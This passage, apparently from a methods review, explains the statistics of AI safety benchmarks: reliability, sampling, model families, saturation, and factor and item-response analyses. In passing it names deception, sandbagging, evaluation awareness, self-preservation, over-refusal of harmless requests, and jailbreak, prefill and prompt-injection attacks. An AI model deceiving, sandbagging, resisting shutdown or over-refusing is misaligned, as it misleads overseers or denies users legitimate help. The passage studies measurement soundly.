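Suppose willingness to help with fraud and willingness to help with theft correlate at 0.95 across models, making them practically one construct. If the two scores have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.95 × √0.42, or 0.62. A reader who took that figure at face value would conclude that the categories only partly overlap. With these reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would be observed as about 0.65. Doubling the number of items in both categories would raise the reliabilities to 0.75 and 0.82, and the observed correlation to 0.75.

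The ceiling can be much lower than this. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges used in occupational measurement, reports that average ratings from random halves of the human raters correlated at only 0.049 across occupations. That implies a reliability of 0.093, so even an error-free measure's correlation with those ratings could be no higher than about 0.30.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this correction and warns that it widens the uncertainty when reliabilities are low. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), the corrected correlation between two measures of training images had an impossible absolute value, above 1, in 70 of 100 image classes. Dividing by a number near zero turns small errors into large ones. A corrected correlation is therefore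 worth reporting next to the raw one only when both scores are reasonably reliable.

Errors that aren't independent can inflate the correlation between two categories instead of attenuating it. This happens, for example, when a judge wrongly marks a certain style of refusal as unsafe in both.

### Sampling each prompt more than once

Some of the noise comes from randomness in how models generate text. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped between repeated runs at an average rate of 7.8% at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0, and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. A single response agreed with the verdict from several responses 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt.

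Even at 92.5% agreement, flips of this kind can hide the structure of a matrix. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, showed this with a simulation before they tested real models on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages. They generated artificial pass/fail data with a known one-factor structure, then calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of item scores that captures the most variation between models. With one sample per prompt, it recovered only 24% of the variance. With ten samples it recovered 73%, and with thirty more than 85%. A researcher who saw only the 24% might have concluded that safety has many dimensions, although the data had only one. Zhang and colleagues used ten samples per prompt for the real models, which meant collecting 1.9 million responses.

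Repeated sampling averages out a model's randomness, but not a judge's consistent mistakes. How much the randomness affects scores depends on the scoring rule. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to the same models several times. On a benchmark scored by a classifier, the typical model's scores were inconsistent across repeats on 2.8% of items. The figure was 25% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness that they scored by how similar each answer was to reference answers.

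Test dates also matter, because a model reached through an online service can change while keeping the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one such model's results changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items in two months, when they expected 2.0%. If a team tests hate speech in March and privacy in May, a change like that could be mistaken for a difference between the categories.

### The mix of models

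Even perfectly reliable scores can mislead if the models differ too much in overall quality. Suppose each category score is the sum of a model's general quality and something specific to the category, and that these parts are unrelated. If both categories have the same mix, then:

correlation = variance of general quality ÷ (variance of general quality + variance of the specific part)

When the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5. If we then add some much weaker and much stronger models, so that the standard deviation of general quality triples, its variance grows ninefold. The correlation rises to 0.9, although the categories have not changed.

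Very large pools of models call for caution, partly because they can mix very different kinds of model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 591 models from a public leaderboard, in which one factor explained 85% of the variance across 12 ability benchmarks. The leaderboard accepted small hobby projects as well as large commercial-scale models, so some of that 85% probably reflects the range of models entered.

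A narrow pool has the opposite effect, since a real connection is hard to see among models that barely differ. The best pool depends on the decision the scores will inform. A company choosing among this year's leading models should care about correlations among those models, even if the correlations would be higher in a more varied group.

### Seven models and eighteen

The sample size for a correlation between categories is the number of models. A benchmark that tests seven models on 10,000 prompts gives precise scores but only seven data points for the correlation.

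Wang and colleagues compared two benchmarks and found an apparent trade-off across seven models that disappeared across eighteen. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each record is unsafe. A model's specificity is the share of harmless records that it correctly clears. AgentHarm measures how far a model gets with harmful tasks when it acts as an agent itself. Across seven models, specificity and AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation (a correlation between the two orderings of the models) of −0.64, which suggested that models that avoid harmful tasks also raise more false alarms. Across eighteen models, the correlation was +0.02.

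When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the eighteen models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. So the trade-off may have been due to chance. For a correlation of −0.64 across seven independent models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.94 to +0.22, which includes zero.

The larger sample doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated, though, because the same approximation gives an interval of −0.45 to +0.48 around the correlation of +0.02. Wang and colleagues calculate that a study of eighteen models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.62 or stronger. Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within 0.1 would take roughly 220 independent models.

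Fonseca Rivera and colleagues came close to that number, with 192 models on eight benchmarks, but found that even this sample was small for claims about single items. They used item response theory (IRT), which predicts each response from the model's ability and the item's properties. One of those properties is discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it. They randomly split the models into two halves, fitted IRT separately to each, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, those items kept an average of only 28% of that discrimination in the other half, over ten random splits. On HarmBench they kept 38%.

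The cause is chance combined with selection. If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the item's best-fitting discrimination is infinite. With hundreds of items and fewer than a hundred models, a few items will come close to this by luck, and the top 25 will include them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added priors, which are assumptions made before seeing the data, in this case that extreme values are unlikely. With priors, the AdvBench items kept 68% of their discrimination and the HarmBench items 76%. That is a large improvement, but a list of "best items" from one set of models would still look noticeably worse on the next.

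### Models from the same family

Statistical formulas usually assume that test-takers are independent, and language models aren't. Models from one developer often share training data and safety training, and sometimes a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, are more likely to give the same wrong answer. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) removes differences in ability and still finds that, of 276 pairs of models, a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models have the most similar remaining errors. Both results come from ability tests, but shared safety training gives at least as much reason to expect similar refusals.

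Suppose one developer trains its model heavily to avoid hate speech but neglects privacy, then releases twelve variants of that model. A researcher who tests all twelve will count one company's decision twelve times, and may mistake its effect for a general relationship between the two categories.

The MultiJail study shows how much this can shrink a sample. Its 61 "configurations" are 16 base models at up to four randomness settings each. A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

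effective number = number of rows ÷ (1 + (average group size − 1) × similarity within groups)

Zhang and colleagues put the similarity of ability estimates within a base model at 0.997, where 1 means identical. The effective number is therefore 61 ÷ (1 + 2.81 × 0.997), or about 16. They also refitted their IRT model to the 16 base models alone and got nearly the same ability rankings and language effects. The refit supports those results but doesn't test how many factors there are.

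Deciding which models belong to the same family takes some care. Four developers account for 88 of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, but related models can also come from different developers. The list includes models from Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek that have "Llama" in their names because they are built on Meta's Llama models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos address a similar problem by keeping one configuration per model, because near-duplicates make scores look more predictable than they are.

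Resampling by family, or the cluster bootstrap, deals with much of the problem. The researcher builds many samples by drawing whole families of models at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. The researcher then recalculates the correlation for each sample and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of results.

Wang and colleagues did this by developer for their strongest result, a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for general knowledge. The interval was 0.17 to 0.97, so the link is probably real but its strength is very uncertain. A simpler check is to leave out one developer at a time, which gave values from −0.22 to +0.39 for the correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm. Both checks are rough with only eight developers, and testing another dozen models from the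 same eight would not help much.

### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point where the top models score near the maximum and can no longer be statistically distinguished. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review that cites this work, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The rate was not much lower for benchmarks under two years old (42.9%) than for those over five years old (54.5%).

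Safety benchmarks are especially prone to scores bunching near the maximum because developers train their models to refuse the most familiar harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on a set of 1,000 attacks from Anthropic's red-teaming work. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 314 fine-grained risk categories, none of 82 models scored that high.

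If every model scores 100% in two categories, the correlation between them is undefined. If almost every model does, the correlation depends on a handful of failures. In one version of Wang and colleagues' jailbreak test, which used a single role-play prompt, 11 of 22 models refused everything, and the adjusted correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. Averaging over three attack prompts left no model with a perfect score and raised the correlation to 0.72, because the perfect scores had hidden part of the connection.

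Lopsided items can also create a false difference. Unequal failure rates limit the correlation between two items, just as unequal frequencies limit phi between a rare label and a common one. If 5% of models fail one item and 50% fail another, their correlation cannot exceed 0.23. Items may then group by difficulty, which can look like two constructs even when difficulty is the only difference.

### Turning grades into passes

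Judges often give graded scores, which researchers convert to pass or fail. Zhang and colleagues used a scale from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal) and counted 4 and 5 as safe. A 4 means the model refused the harmful part but gave some general information. Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it got the judge's highest safety rating. They acknowledge that this discards information about severity.

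The choice of cutoff can determine the result. Imagine that half of a group of models always get 5 on cybercrime and 4 on medical advice, and the other half get the reverse. With a cutoff of 4, every model passes everything, so there is no correlation to calculate. With a cutoff of 5, the correlation is −1. The choice probably matters less in the MultiJail data, because most responses got a 1 or a 5, and a statistical model fitted to the full scale ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

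Researchers also need a rule for scoring invalid answers. On InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, Llama 3.1 8B gave valid answers on only 116 of 300 items. Its safety score is 12.3% if every invalid answer counts as a successful attack and 73.7% if they all count as safe.

### A checklist

1. Save every prompt, response, score, date and setting, not just the averages.
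2. Sample each prompt several times, and report the reliability of each category score.
3. Choose models that suit the decision, with one configuration per base model.
4. Resample by family, then leave out each family in turn.
5. Count how many items in each category still separate the models, and add harder ones where few do.
6. Repeat the analysis with a second cutoff, and with invalid answers counted both ways.
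7. Check any claim about particular items on models that played no part in choosing them.

### Open item-level data

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run already produces the necessary data and argues that publishing it should be normal practice. Several sets of safety results are already available. HELM Safety, a Stanford project, supplied four of the six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed.

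| Data | Models | Items | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 base models | 3,150 (315 prompts in ten languages) | Few independent models |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Up to 192 | 5,255 across eight benchmarks | One response per item |
| HELM Safety, as used by Spagliardi and colleagues | 77 to 82 | 7,194 across four benchmarks | Saturation on some benchmarks |
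| Wang and colleagues | Up to 22 on the four audited benchmarks | 44 to 571 per benchmark | One run per model |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos have also published a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, though only 23.3% of its cells contain a score. Each score is a model's overall result on a benchmark, so the table can show that two benchmarks rank models alike, but not how reliable either benchmark's scores are or which items produced the agreement.

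## Counting the dimensions behind the scores with factor analysis

Factor analysis estimates how many underlying factors explain a set of scores and how strongly each score loads on them. Three studies from 2026 applied it or a similar method to the safety scores of language models. Petrova and Burden found one dimension behind 37 behaviours, Zhang and colleagues found one behind 18 harm categories, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three behind eight benchmarks. These findings disagree less than the counts suggest, because the usual methods can find one dimension even when the scores come from two distinct but related constructs.

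### The factor model

Factor analysis starts from the correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of scores across models. It splits this table into a part that scores share and a part that each score has to itself:

R = Λ Φ Λᵀ + Ψ

R is the correlation matrix. Λ holds the loadings, with one row per score and one column per factor, and Λᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Φ holds the correlations between factors and is unrelated to the phi coefficient for yes/no labels. Ψ holds the unique variance of each score, which is noise plus whatever only that score measures.

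In an invented example, cybercrime and weapons scores depend on a refusal factor, while deception and manipulation scores depend on an honesty factor. All four loadings are 0.8, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. Two categories on the same factor should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two categories on different factors at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The factors account for 0.64 of each score's variance, and the remaining 0.36 is unique.

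| | Cybercrime | Weapons | Deception | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weapons | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Deception | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Manipulation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

A researcher has only this table and must work back to the factors.

### Eigenvalues

An eigenvalue is the amount of variation between models that one weighted sum of the scores captures. In the example, the largest eigenvalue comes from weighting all four categories equally, and it equals the sum of each row of the correlation matrix, 1 + 0.64 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 2.28. Giving deception and manipulation negative weights contrasts them with the other two categories and gives an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.64 − 0.32 − 0.32 = 1.00. The other two eigenvalues are 0.36 each. The four add up to 4, the number of scores, so the first component accounts for 57% of the variance and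 the second for 25%.

Two factors produced this table, yet the first component takes more than half of the variance. That share is largely a restatement of the average correlation. If *k* scores have an average correlation of r̄, then:

share of the first component ≥ (1 + (*k* − 1) × r̄) ÷ *k*

These weighted sums are principal components, which do not account for unique variance. Kearns argues that this makes them likely to overfit to the benchmarks in the analysis and generalise less well to new ones. Factor analysis sets unique variance aside before identifying shared dimensions.

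### Deciding how many factors to keep

When there are few models, chance correlations alone can produce a large first component. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how large:

1. Shuffle each column of scores separately, or generate random numbers, so that the table keeps its size but the scores are unrelated.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues, and repeat many times.
3. For the largest eigenvalue, the second largest and so on, find the value that 95% of the random tables stay below.
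4. Keep factors for as long as the real eigenvalue is above the random value at the same rank.

Wang and colleagues did this with 18 models and five scores, three from agent-safety benchmarks and two from knowledge tests. In their shuffled data, which have no underlying factor, the first eigenvalue had a median of 1.71, or 34% of the variance. The first eigenvalue in the real data had to exceed 2.18 for them to keep a factor. When they ranked the models on each score, the first component explained 40.8% of the variance, an eigenvalue of about 2.04, so they kept no factors. With raw scores, it explained 48.7%, an eigenvalue of about 2.4, which is above the threshold. They sensibly claim no underlying factor.

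Parallel analysis can also miss factors that exist. In the four-category example, the second eigenvalue is 1.00, and the second largest of four eigenvalues from random data is usually a little above 1. So the method would usually keep only one factor, however many models the researcher tested. A variant that removes unique variance first would keep both factors if the researcher tested enough models.

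A strong factor makes this problem worse, an effect that Dobriban and Owen (2017) call shadowing in *Deterministic parallel analysis*. The random tables contain as much total variance as the real one, so the threshold for a second factor isn't adjusted for the variance the first has already explained. They propose deflation, which removes each factor before testing for the next. In simulations for *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), shadowing occurred only when the stronger signal was more than four times as strong as the weaker one.

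Another approach is to fit models with one, two, three or more factors and measure how badly each reproduces the observed correlations. The best single factor for the example gives every pair a correlation of about 0.43, which is 0.21 too low within pairs and 0.11 too high between them. Two common indices summarise such errors:

RMSEA = √((χ² − *df*) ÷ (*df* × (*N* − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − *df*) ÷ (χ₀² − *df*₀)

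Here χ² measures misfit and grows with the sample, *N* is the number of models tested, and *df* is the number of correlations minus the number of estimated quantities. The subscript 0 marks a baseline in which no scores are related. In both formulas, a negative χ² − *df* counts as zero. By convention, an RMSEA below 0.06 is a close fit and a CFI above 0.95 is an acceptable one.

### Rotation

Choosing the number of factors doesn't settle the loadings, because many sets of loadings reproduce the same table. In the example, the researcher could report either of two solutions that fit equally well. The first has one factor on which every category loads at 0.69, and an uncorrelated second factor on which cybercrime and weapons load at 0.40 and the other two at −0.40. The second has the refusal and honesty factors, which correlate at 0.5, with each category loading at 0.8 on one factor and 0 on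 the other.

Rotation means choosing among these solutions, usually to make each score load strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest. Oblimin rotation, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, allows the factors to correlate. It suits harm categories better than a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated, because few people would expect refusal and honesty to be unrelated.

When most correlations between scores are positive, factor analysis nearly always gives a first unrotated factor on which almost every score loads positively. This "general factor" may be a useful summary, but it appears whether or not the scores measure distinct constructs.

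### Separating a general factor from category factors

A bifactor model asks how much of each score is general and how much belongs to its category. In the standard version, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) defines it, each item loads on a general factor and on exactly one specific factor. The general and specific factors are uncorrelated, so the variance divides neatly:

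score variance = (general loading)² + (specific loading)² + unique variance

In the example, only the general factor connects categories from different pairs, so the squared general loading must be 0.32. Categories in the same pair correlate at 0.64, which leaves another 0.32 for the specific factor. The unique part is still 0.36.

*Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* (2026) gives the general factor's share as the sum of its squared loadings divided by the total variance. Here that is 32%, compared with 57% for the first principal component of the same table. The difference affects whether to report refusal and honesty separately. If 0.60 of each score's variance were general and only 0.04 specific, separate reporting would add very little. With 0.32 general and 0.32 specific, reporting only a single total discards half of the variance the scores share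 with one another.

Bifactor models assume uncorrelated factors, which is convenient but not very realistic. *AI Cartography* (2026), which proposes these models for ability benchmarks, acknowledges that real capabilities are unlikely to be organised this way. The models also need a lot of data, because a researcher would have to estimate 74 loadings for 37 behaviours. None of the three safety studies fitted a bifactor model.

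### One component behind 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden dropped 27 of their 904 scenarios because every model had scored the same on them, then averaged each of 24 models' judge scores for each behaviour. They ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table of 24 models by 37 behaviours. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. Only the first passed parallel analysis, with an eigenvalue of 22.28 where random data would rarely exceed 5.34. All but one of the behaviours loaded positively on it. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment is a single construct, much like general intelligence in people.

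Some of the pairwise correlations are very high. Deception correlated with manipulation resistance at 0.925, and strategic deception correlated with both, at 0.932 and 0.934. Petrova and Burden define manipulation resistance as resisting users' attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, so these correlations don't show that a separate score for models manipulating users is redundant. Epistemic manipulation is their measure of models manipulating users' beliefs. It loads on the first component at 0.869 and deception loads at 0.955, which implies a correlation of about 0.83 between them if the first component is all they share. That is still high, but it allows the two scores to differ more.

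The evidence for a single construct is weaker than it looks. Petrova and Burden point to four indicators that agree: the parallel analysis, the 60.2%, the mostly positive correlations (95.3% of pairs, with a mean of 0.54), and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. Alpha estimates how consistently a set of scores ranks the models, and for standardised scores it follows from the number of scores and their average correlation:

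alpha = *k* × r̄ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × r̄) = 37 × 0.54 ÷ (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.978

So alpha adds no information beyond the mean correlation, and it can be high even when the scores measure two unrelated constructs. If 36 scores measure two such constructs, 18 each, and scores for the same construct correlate at 0.7, the mean correlation over all pairs is 0.34 and alpha is 0.95. The first component's 60.2% share of the variance is not much more informative, because a mean correlation of 0.54 across 37 scores guarantees a share of at least 55%.

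The parallel analysis is better evidence. The first eigenvalue, 22.28, is far larger than chance would produce, so the behaviours have something in common. Whether they have only one thing in common depends on the second eigenvalue, about 2.9, and shadowing could affect the answer. The usual threshold for a second component in a table of this size is well above 2.9, but it assumes that the first component accounts for none of the variance. A rough calculation from the published loadings suggests that, with the first component removed, noise alone could produce an eigenvalue of 2.5 to 3. The second eigenvalue therefore doesn't show whether there is a real second component, and 24 models are too few to settle it, as Petrova and Burden partly acknowledge.

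They present self-preservation as the exception because it loaded at −0.113, which they take to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour. But a model earns a 5 on a self-preservation scenario by supporting human control, for instance by saying that a switch that can shut it down should stay in place. A negative loading would therefore mean the reverse, that models with better scores elsewhere supported human control slightly less. The loading is too small to support either reading. If the 24 models were independent, the 95% interval around it would run from about −0.49 to +0.30. At most, the data support the conclusion that this score is largely unrelated to the others.

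Sandbagging, or hiding one's capabilities, and evaluation awareness also loaded weakly, at 0.232 and 0.365, because both scores are close to saturation, which limits their correlations with anything else. Prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply, loaded at only 0.493 even though the models' averages varied widely, from 1.80 to 4.76. The first component accounts for about a quarter of that variation, so resistance to these attacks is a better candidate for a separate dimension than most of the behaviours with their own category names.

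The loadings also provide little support for the benchmark's six categories. Within honesty alone they range from 0.232 to 0.955, and the items most similar to deception are in the non-manipulation category. Petrova and Burden introduced the categories for ease of interpretation, so these results don't contradict them, but an analyst shouldn't treat the category averages as measures of six constructs.

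In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers calculated the first component from all but one of a set of alignment evaluations, then used it to predict models' scores on the one left out. This test is harder to pass through arithmetic alone because the component doesn't include the scores it predicts. The predictions worked, and the component was associated with evaluations of deception, factuality and harmful sycophancy. This is good evidence for a shared dimension that extends beyond refusal, but it doesn't exclude a second dimension, because two factors that correlate at 0.5 would also allow such predictions.

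### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used scores for whole benchmarks. They fitted an IRT model to each of eight benchmarks, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score for every item.

One factor explained 47% of the variance and fit the data poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in ten ability benchmarks across 156 models. Safety benchmarks therefore seem to have considerably less in common than ability benchmarks.

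| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other | Language model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text similarity model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | String matching for both |

Refusal strictness is the most convincing of the three. HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. So models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. In an unweighted average of the three benchmark scores, these opposite tendencies would cancel out.

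The other two factors each depend on two benchmarks, which makes them fragile because a single correlation largely defines each one. That correlation is 0.52 for TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and 0.58 for AdvBench and Health-ORSC. The factors' names are also debatable. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so it's an odd benchmark to define truthfulness. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, which aren't especially contextual.

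AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks in the set scored by string matching, in which a program looks for set phrases in the response, such as a standard apology at the start of a refusal. On both tests, a model can fail by refusing in unusual words or pass by apologising and then helping. The "contextual harm" factor may therefore be a method effect that reflects differences in how models phrase refusals. This is an inference that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues neither propose nor test. An easy check would be to rescore both sets of saved responses with the judge used for HarmBench and repeat the analysis. If the factor still appeared, the case for it would be much stronger.

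Scoring methods line up with the other factors too, since language models judge every benchmark on the refusal factor and none of the other benchmarks. But scoring alone is not a convincing explanation for every factor, because models could plausibly have a general tendency to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and the two truthfulness benchmarks use different scorers. Still, eight benchmarks are too few to separate the effects of content and scoring.

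Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are cautious about settling on three factors because their criteria disagree. The CFI and one version of parallel analysis favour three, the version based on principal components favours two, and the RMSEA never indicates a close fit. The good CFI is also less impressive because a three-factor model estimates 21 quantities to reproduce the 28 correlations among the eight scores.

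As a check, they fitted statistical models with one to four dimensions directly to 5,055 items and measured how well each predicted the responses of AI models left out of the fitting. A second dimension improved the log-likelihood, a measure of predictive accuracy, by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. Two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises complexity more heavily. They conclude that at least two dimensions are robust and a third is plausible, which seems right.

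The refusal strictness factor was almost uncorrelated with the truthfulness factor (0.01) but correlated with the contextual harm factor at 0.65. The 0.01 should be interpreted cautiously, because the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which belongs to the refusal group, correlated with TruthfulQA at −0.56. If each benchmark depended only on its own factor, that correlation would be close to zero, so at least one of the two must also measure something else.

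### One factor behind 18 harm categories

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing harm categories in the ordinary sense. They used MultiJail, whose 18 categories include theft, hate speech, self-harm, weapons and fraud. In a factor analysis of the safe and unsafe responses themselves, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above the ratio of 3 they had set for treating the data as one-dimensional. They conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism.

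The ratio has an awkward property. Imagine two equally large groups of items, each with its own factor, and let the factors correlate at φ. With many items and little noise:

first eigenvalue ÷ second eigenvalue ≈ (1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ)

A ratio of 3 therefore corresponds to two factors that correlate at 0.5, and a ratio of 7.37 to two that correlate at 0.76. Few people would call two psychological traits identical because they correlated at 0.76. Using HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.785 between a factor for direct requests and a factor for requests embedded in a longer context, yet they find that two factors predict responses better than one. Zhang and colleagues' result is compatible with two strongly correlated factors like these.

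They also report a Kaiser–Meyer-Olkin value of 0.942 out of a maximum of 1, which indicates that the data are suitable for factor analysis but not how many factors there are.

A more informative check is to fit a single factor and measure the correlations between prompts that it leaves unexplained. These averaged 0.027 within categories and 0.004 between them, so the categories make a detectable but very small difference. This is the study's best evidence that the 18 categories don't correspond to 18 dispositions, or to anything like that number.

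Other results fit a single factor less well. If one factor affected all categories equally, the categories would rank in largely the same order of difficulty for every model. But agreement between the models' rankings was 0.465, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The rank of fraud, for example, varied a good deal between configurations, though requests for personal information were the easiest to refuse in nearly all of them. Some of this variation may be noise, since average safety rates by category all fell between 86.5% and 97.8%.

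Zhang and colleagues also cite high correlations between the 18 category scores, but these are weaker evidence than the analysis of single responses because MultiJail gives some prompts several labels. A question about sending anthrax by post counts under both violence and weapons, so one unsafe answer lowers both scores. Shared prompts raise the correlation between two categories even if models treat the other prompts in those categories differently. The analysis of single responses avoids this problem.

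The mix of models also matters. In four of the five model families, no configuration gave unsafe responses more than 11.8% of the time. The fifth, xAI's Grok, reached 28.1%, and its worst results came from versions that don't reason before answering. Much of the variation along the dominant factor may therefore reflect the difference between a few Grok models and all the others. Repeating the analysis without Grok would show whether the factor also describes differences among the remaining models.

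Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, a separate benchmark with 14 harm categories, and the ratio fell to 3.31, which they call borderline. By the formula above, this corresponds to two factors that correlate at about 0.54. XSafety may be more varied, since it includes types of attack, such as hijacking a model's goal, alongside topics of harm. But they collected only one response per prompt, which was too few to recover the single factor in their simulation, so the lower ratio may just reflect noise. Sampling each XSafety prompt ten times, as they did for MultiJail, would be worthwhile.

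### Why the counts differ

| | Petrova and Burden | Zhang and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Average score for each of 37 behaviours | Responses to single prompts | Ability on each of eight benchmarks |
| Models | 24 | 61 configurations of 16 base models | 134 |
| Scoring | One judge | One judge | Varies by benchmark |
| Separate test of over-refusal | No | No | Yes |
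| Main result | First component takes 60.2% | Eigenvalue ratio of 7.37 | Three factors explain 77% |

The unit of analysis limits what a study can find. A benchmark score such as HarmBench's combines cybercrime with harassment, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not have discovered that models treat the two differently. Their three factors separate kinds of test, and are not evidence for or against harm categories within a test. Zhang and colleagues could have found differences between topics, but nearly all of their prompts test the same kind of decision, whether to refuse. The two results are fairly consistent with each other, since topics of harmful request have a lot in common, while refusing a request and telling the truth have much less.

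This doesn't explain Petrova and Burden's result, because their behaviours include honesty, power-seeking and privacy as well as refusal. Their result may partly reflect the use of one judge, Claude Opus 4.5, to score every scenario on the same form of scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve AI judges of student essays for halo, which occurs when a rater's overall impression affects ratings of separate traits. It found that the judges' ratings of different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26 after adjusting for essay quality. Petrova and Burden's judge rated different behaviours in different conversations, so its impression of one conversation couldn't directly affect its ratings of other behaviours. But if it favoured one model's tone, that could raise the model's scores on every behaviour. Mixing scoring methods has the opposite risk of creating factors that reflect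 differences between the scorers, as may have happened with contextual harm.

Tests of over-refusal change what the refusal dimension means, because without them a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe. MultiJail even rewards this to some extent, since an AI judge rated 45 of its 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Including OR-Bench-Hard doesn't add a dimension by itself, because it falls on the same axis as HarmBench with the sign reversed, but it does help separate contextual harm from refusal strictness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC don't have HarmBench's strong negative relation to OR-Bench-Hard, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the two dimensions separate. Without OR-Bench-Hard, the two factors might well have merged.

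The range of models probably isn't the main reason for the different counts. A wider range of overall quality usually strengthens a general factor, but the study with the widest range, from a billion parameters to about a trillion, found the weakest general factor. General capability might complicate this argument by raising some safety scores and lowering others. In Petrova and Burden's data, the general factor correlated with an index of capability at 0.72. The simpler explanation is that the eight benchmarks vary more in what they test and how they score it.

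A study could separate most of these explanations by testing more than a hundred models on all 37 behaviours and a set of harmless requests, with at least two judges scoring each response. Researchers could then fit a single factor, several correlated factors and a bifactor model to the same scores, and compare how well each predicts the behaviour of model families left out of the fitting.

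## Testing categories item by item with item response theory

If a group of AI models passes 92% of a benchmark's hate speech items but only 37% of its cybercrime items, the two categories might measure different constructs, or the cybercrime items might just be harder. Item response theory (IRT) can distinguish between these explanations by estimating each item's difficulty and then testing whether a single ability accounts for the rest of the pattern. In safety tests, "ability" means a tendency to give responses that the benchmark scores as safe.

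### Harder or different

The simplest IRT model is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), which is the Rasch model in its pass/fail form:

P(pass) = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the AI model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. An AI model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing.

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds the item's discrimination, *a*:

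P(pass) = σ(*a* × (θ − *b*))

In the table below, both items have a discrimination of 1.5. The hate speech item has a difficulty of −2, and the cybercrime item has a difficulty of 0.5. The weakest model has an ability of −1, so its probability of passing the cybercrime item is σ(1.5 × (−1 − 0.5)) = σ(−2.25), or about 0.10.

| Ability | Hate speech item (*b* = −2) | Cybercrime item (*b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
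| −1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.37 |

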